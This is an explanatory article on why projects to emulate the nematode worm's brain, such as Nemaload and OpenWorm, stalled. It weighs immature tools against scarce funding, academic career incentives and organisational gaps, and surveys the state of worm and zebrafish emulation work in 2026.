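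Function varies too. In the atlas, the same stimulus could produce responses that differed in size, timing and even sign between worms and between trials. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that worms can learn within a minute-long trial. An average over many trials may therefore mix different brain states.

Averaging across animals is also risky, as the study of single neurons cited under the 2021 post shows. The researchers collected many simulated neurons that each fired one spike per burst, although their internal settings differed. When they built a neuron from the average settings, it fired three spikes per burst. The settings that produced one spike formed a curved region, and the average fell outside it.

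Haspel and colleagues know about this problem. They argue that with enough data, researchers could measure the spread of values as well as the average, and might find several distinct solutions. Researchers could then build hundreds of slightly different simulated worms and check whether these vary as real worms do. This could work if the data show which values occur together. But a 10-second recording in which only two neurons are stimulated shows very little about any one worm, so researchers would have to infer most of the combinations statistically.

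The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025) proposes collecting several kinds of data from the same worm. Researchers would stimulate and record a living worm's neurons, then preserve the worm, physically expand its tissue so that fine detail is visible under an ordinary light microscope, and map its connections and many of its molecules. Existing data on activity, wiring and molecules come from different worms, which makes them hard to combine. With matched data from many animals, researchers could learn how a synapse's visible features relate to its strength, and perhaps eventually estimate a worm's weights from its preserved body. They would test the resulting model by, for example, removing an ion channel from both the model and a real worm and comparing the two. Researchers would still have to discover what many of those molecules do, which is a large open question.

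### Has anyone uploaded a worm?

No group appears to have passed Kaufman's upload test by late 2026. The recent models describe a generic worm, and some do not try to match a living one closely. For example, *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) simulated 188 head neurons to test a mathematical idea about delayed influences, using Randi's atlas to calibrate the output. Liu and colleagues state that the model does not establish any such mechanism in living animals.

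Haspel's programme would not pass the test even if it fully succeeded, because it leaves out learning, which happens too slowly to study in short recordings.

Measuring one particular worm is also much harder than measuring worms in general. In a 40-minute session, Randi's team had time for about 80 stimuli. The head alone has 188 neurons, so the team could not have stimulated each one even once in the same animal.

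## How much was due to money and careers rather than science?

Nemaload never had the backing of an established laboratory, as Randi's atlas did. In a comment on *Whole Brain Emulation*, Dalrymple said he first received on the order of $10,000 from Google co-founder Larry Page, and then on the order of $100,000 from investor Peter Thiel. He put the full cost at about $1 million, so he had raised roughly a tenth of it when Thiel "lost interest in seeing it through".

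That phrase describes only one funder, and Dalrymple gave no reason for Thiel's decision. He also didn't say that Page had lost interest. The wider claim that nobody was interested in the technology rests on the job applicant's memory of Dalrymple's workshop talk.

Dalrymple's own comments support a narrower claim, that few researchers took up the work after him. He thought that very little work towards a machine for uploading worms was done from 2014 through 2017. Once or twice, an undergraduate summer intern in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT looked into it for a month. Dalrymple thought this made up 3 to 8% of the world's effort.

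If one month was 8% of the total, the total was 12.5 months of work. If two months were 3%, it was about 67 months. Spread over four years, that is equivalent to between about 0.25 and 1.4 full-time researchers. These figures depend on the accuracy of Dalrymple's impression of a period when he was no longer involved. They also leave out people building useful tools for other reasons. By 2016, for example, several groups were recording from large numbers of neurons in freely moving worms, though they were not trying to upload one.

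### Why didn't another researcher take over?

Another user asked Dalrymple why nobody had hired a doctoral student or postdoc for the job, and whether money was the reason. He replied that he couldn't say for sure, because there were many possible explanations and it was hard to tell which factors had held the work back and which were side effects. His best explanation was that the project did not suit an academic career.

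He gave three conditions for a project that does. It should require an advance in only one narrow specialty, the researcher's own. That advance should be very likely to produce a scientifically meaningful result, such as a new explanation of a natural phenomenon, or at least a tool that other scientists can immediately see a use for. The project should also have a plausible link to medicine.

Nemaload met none of these conditions. Its worms, microscope, automation and statistical model all had to work together, so a biologist who improved the worms would still have had to wait for the microscope.

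A partly finished Nemaload would also have been hard to publish. Its purpose was to measure everything, and measurements alone don't explain a phenomenon. A commenter on *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* had similarly written that most electrical studies of the worm tested particular hypotheses rather than trying to measure all the connection strengths. Other laboratories might have wanted Nemaload's instrument, but only once it worked.

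The link to medicine was also weak, since treating patients doesn't require an uploaded worm. In 2025, though, Boyden and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued in The Transmitter that simulating brains from well-understood parts could make drug development less risky, and that researchers might one day screen drugs in a digital worm. This is plausible in the long term, but it depends on findings in the worm carrying over to mammals.

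Dalrymple thought that the first condition had become less of an obstacle since about 2018, and that a determined researcher could get around part of the second. His example was Michael Skuhersky, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory who was working explicitly in this direction by 2020. Another of Boyden's students, Davy Deng, now works on worm emulation but still meets some resistance. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, he finds that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while people in Boston tend to look suspicious.

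Randi's atlas fits Dalrymple's explanation well. It needed several kinds of expertise, which one laboratory had by then managed to bring together. It also showed that some signals travel outside the wiring, a finding biologists cared about whether or not anyone ever emulates a worm.

### How did the post weigh the two kinds of cause?

niconiconi ended by calling the lack of study and funding "a main reason" for the slow progress. The word "a" leaves room for others, including the "unsolvable difficulties" that the post first asked about. niconiconi never ranked the causes or estimated how much sooner a well-funded project would have succeeded.

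The scientific problems are hard to rank against those of money and careers because each set makes the other worse. Tools don't get developed without funding, and funders and students see little promise in a field without tools. Still, one can ask what Dalrymple could have bought with the missing $900,000 in 2012.

He probably could not have bought the brighter calcium proteins and faster microscopes that arrived over the next few years. Neuroscientists wanted these tools for many animals, and other funders were already paying for them. The money could have kept a small team together until the tools arrived, and that team could then have worked on the conflict between imaging and stimulation, which Leifer's group solved only in 2023.

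The state of the technology is probably enough to explain why Dalrymple missed his 2014 forecast. Neglect better explains the years after that, when the tools were arriving but, by his account, almost nobody was trying to build an uploading machine with them. He similarly wrote that he had been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, given the microscopes and machine learning of 2012, but even more overconfident that other people would continue the work.

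His budget may have been overconfident too. Max Schons, who worked on Zanichelli's report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a recent project to record a young zebrafish's brain activity and then map the same brain has cost more than $10 million since 2019. A zebrafish brain is far larger than a worm's, so the costs aren't directly comparable. But the zebrafish researchers had better tools than Dalrymple and still needed hundreds of attempts. If Nemaload would have cost $5 million or $10 million, Thiel could have paid the whole $1 million and the machine would still have been unfinished.

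Brain simulation in general was not short of money. In 2013, the European Union awarded about €1 billion, around a thousand times Nemaload's budget, to the Human Brain Project, neuroscientist Henry Markram's proposal to simulate the human brain. Neil Howard, a commenter on the 2021 post, asked what OpenWorm could have done with $50 million of it. Nobody can know, but money alone is not enough, since the Human Brain Project did not meet its goals. In Asterisk, Skuhersky writes that its failure left a stigma on brain simulation research, which may have made small projects harder to fund.

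### The argument from rockets

The first commenter on the 2021 post, whose account is now anonymous, thought niconiconi had drawn the wrong lesson from the stall. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, and the commenter argued that engineers could have used similar guidance to land a rocket on its tail at around that time. SpaceX first managed it after a launch in 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised in 1970 to do it by 1980 and failed, the commenter reasoned, nobody should have concluded that the feat was centuries away.

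Another user pointed out that the DC-X, an experimental rocket, landed upright in 1993 on a budget of $60 million. If anything, this supports the argument, because engineers succeeded much earlier once someone paid for a serious attempt.

The commenter also estimated that running the worm's brain would take about 3 billion operations per second, while small computer cards could already do more than 200 trillion. The estimate assumed that about ten artificial neurons could stand in for each real one. A reader objected that recent research had needed five to eight layers of 256 artificial neurons each to model a single complex neuron. Even with eight such layers for every worm neuron, the total comes to roughly 140 billion operations per second, less than a thousandth of what the cards could do, so computing power was clearly not the obstacle.

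The main argument is sound as far as it goes. As a made-up example, suppose we initially think a project is equally likely to be easy or hard. A well-funded team would succeed 80% of the time if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. If that team fails, the chance that the project is hard rises from 50% to about 82%. If a poorly funded team would succeed 5% of the time on an easy project and never on a hard one, its failure would raise the chance only to about 51%.

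But the same reasoning doesn't show that the project is easy. The analogy also holds only if the necessary technology already existed. Automatic landing worked in airliners in 1964, but in 2011 nobody had shown they could stimulate a worm's neurons one by one while recording the rest.

Kaufman replied that the commenter had misunderstood what he was using the worm to predict. In 2011, he had used progress on worms to estimate when researchers might emulate a human. He said a closer comparison would be using progress on landing rockets to predict a self-sustaining colony on Mars. He also said he had soon softened his "hundreds of years" to a prediction that nobody would upload a person this century.

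This is a fair defence of Kaufman's aim, but it doesn't address the point about resources. If worm research was slow because hardly anyone was doing it, its pace is weak evidence of how long a well-funded human project would take. The commenter made this objection in a later reply, comparing Kaufman's forecast to predicting New York's 1940 subway tunnels in 1860, before the heavy industry needed to dig them existed. Kaufman asked whether the commenter had a better way to predict technologies that need many breakthroughs.

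The commenter suggested asking whether laboratories had already demonstrated the necessary techniques, whether the technology would earn more than it cost, whether regulation would slow it down, and whether it had a global market. Another user replied that these questions don't really help with timing. They do suggest why the worm was neglected, though. In 2011, laboratories had not demonstrated the techniques together, and an uploaded worm had no obvious buyer. Such a project needs a patron or a public funder, and Dalrymple's main patron had left.

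### Was it the tools, the goals or the organisation?

Skuhersky explains the stall differently. He calls it "a problem of timing" and says little about money. In 2013, he writes, the tools for seeing what happens inside living neurons either did not exist or were not ready for practical use. This explains why the early projects failed, but it is a weaker explanation for the years between the arrival of those tools and his own article in 2025. Skuhersky is also building a simulation with the new tools, so he has a reason to believe that they were what the earlier projects lacked.

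Peter McCluskey, another commenter on the 2021 post, thought that OpenWorm had never focused on whole brain emulation. He had the impression that it tried to be a general platform for biological research and attracted attention by raising vague hopes of helping with problems such as Alzheimer's disease. He guessed, from outside the project, that these broad goals had left it overwhelmed by complexity. If he is right, Dalrymple's third condition may have been a problem for OpenWorm, because promising medical benefits helps win support but adds work. But a narrower OpenWorm would still have lacked measurements from living neurons.

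Larson has a different explanation. He says that funding agencies have given this kind of work little money and that no single laboratory has all the skills the work requires.

Zanichelli and colleagues give equal weight to immature technology and "a critical lack of vertical integration", meaning that no organisation controlled the whole process, from breeding the worms and recording their neurons to building the model. This resembles Dalrymple's first condition and Larson's point about skills. Work that crosses many specialties does not fit well into an individual career or an ordinary laboratory.

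Haspel and colleagues put more weight on data. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), another version of their paper proposing mass experiments on worms, they write that data was "the limiting factor all along" for OpenWorm. They explain the lack of data partly by how scientists work. Nobody had designed experiments to produce the data a faithful simulation needs. Laboratories also lacked common formats and habits for sharing data, so other researchers often could not recover the original recordings from a published paper. Most research on neural circuits used mice, whose brains are far too large for anyone to record completely.

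These accounts mostly agree about what was missing. They differ over whether to blame the state of the tools or the fact that it was nobody's job to combine them. Skuhersky's explanation is probably the best for the period before about 2015. After that, the organisational explanations look stronger, though Leifer's laboratory is a partial counterexample. It developed the worm strain, made the recordings and later helped model them without a new kind of institution. But it has not built an emulation, which would also need a body, senses and learning.

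### Would a dedicated institute help?

Kording proposed a focused research organisation in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Focused Research Organization to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions*. Such an organisation is a team set up like a startup, with a fixed lifespan and one technical goal, but it gives away what it produces. Kording's would measure how every neuron in the worm responds to all its inputs, and would publish its data and code as it went. He argued that the job was too big for one academic laboratory, too complex for a loose collaboration between several, and not profitable enough for investors.

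According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the failures of the early worm projects directly contributed to the idea of focused research organisations. When they published their report in September 2025, none of these organisations was dedicated to the worm, and no such organisation appears to have opened by late 2026. E11 Bio, a focused research organisation that works on brain mapping, is developing tools for the mouse brain.

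*Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, a newsletter article, says that such organisations typically start with $50 million to $100 million for five to seven years of work. It also reports that the non-profit Convergent Research has put $400 million into a dozen of them, or about $33 million each. Even that average is more than thirty times Nemaload's planned budget.

The worm projects that do have funding in 2026 are much smaller. In May, Larson announced the largest single gift in OpenWorm's history (*John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, 2026). White, who led the work on the original connectome, gave his share of the Wiley Prize in Biomedical Sciences, which he had just won with three other researchers. Larson did not state the amount. White said he thought OpenWorm's founding goal might well be attainable with the data now available. The money will pay for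 adding newer connectomes to an online viewer and for students' conference travel, so it won't produce new measurements of living worms.

OpenWorm is also testing whether large language models can help constrain and check its simulations, and has improved its software for comparing connectomes. This should make existing data easier to use, but it doesn't fill the gap that Haspel and colleagues describe.

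Universities still fund work on parts of the problem. For example, Stanford University's *3D optical reconstruction of whole-brain neuropeptidergic connectome in Caenorhabditis elegans* won a seed grant in 2025. The researchers plan to make individual neurons release neuropeptides, then look for changes in gene activity across the same animal to see which cells responded. The results could help modellers add neuropeptides to their simulations. The project suits an academic career much better than Nemaload did, because it addresses a biological question worth answering even if nobody builds an emulation.

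The Carboncopies Foundation, the non-profit that hosted the 2021 workshop with Larson, describes itself as the only organisation devoted to whole brain emulation from data collection through to its effects on people. Its work includes research, education and community building, which is very different from the large experimental programme Kording has in mind.

The whole field is small too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to their report, puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $500 million a year over the past two decades. That figure seems to use a narrow definition of basic neuroscience, but Nemaload's whole budget would still have been 0.2% of one year's total.

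Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for the first accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, and that it could arrive within three to eight years. But he thinks the animal will most likely be a zebrafish rather than a worm. A crawling worm's head moves nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot yet follow. The best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. Researchers have already recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single young zebrafish. So a funder who accepted Schons's argument might finance the first brain emulation without funding any work on worms.
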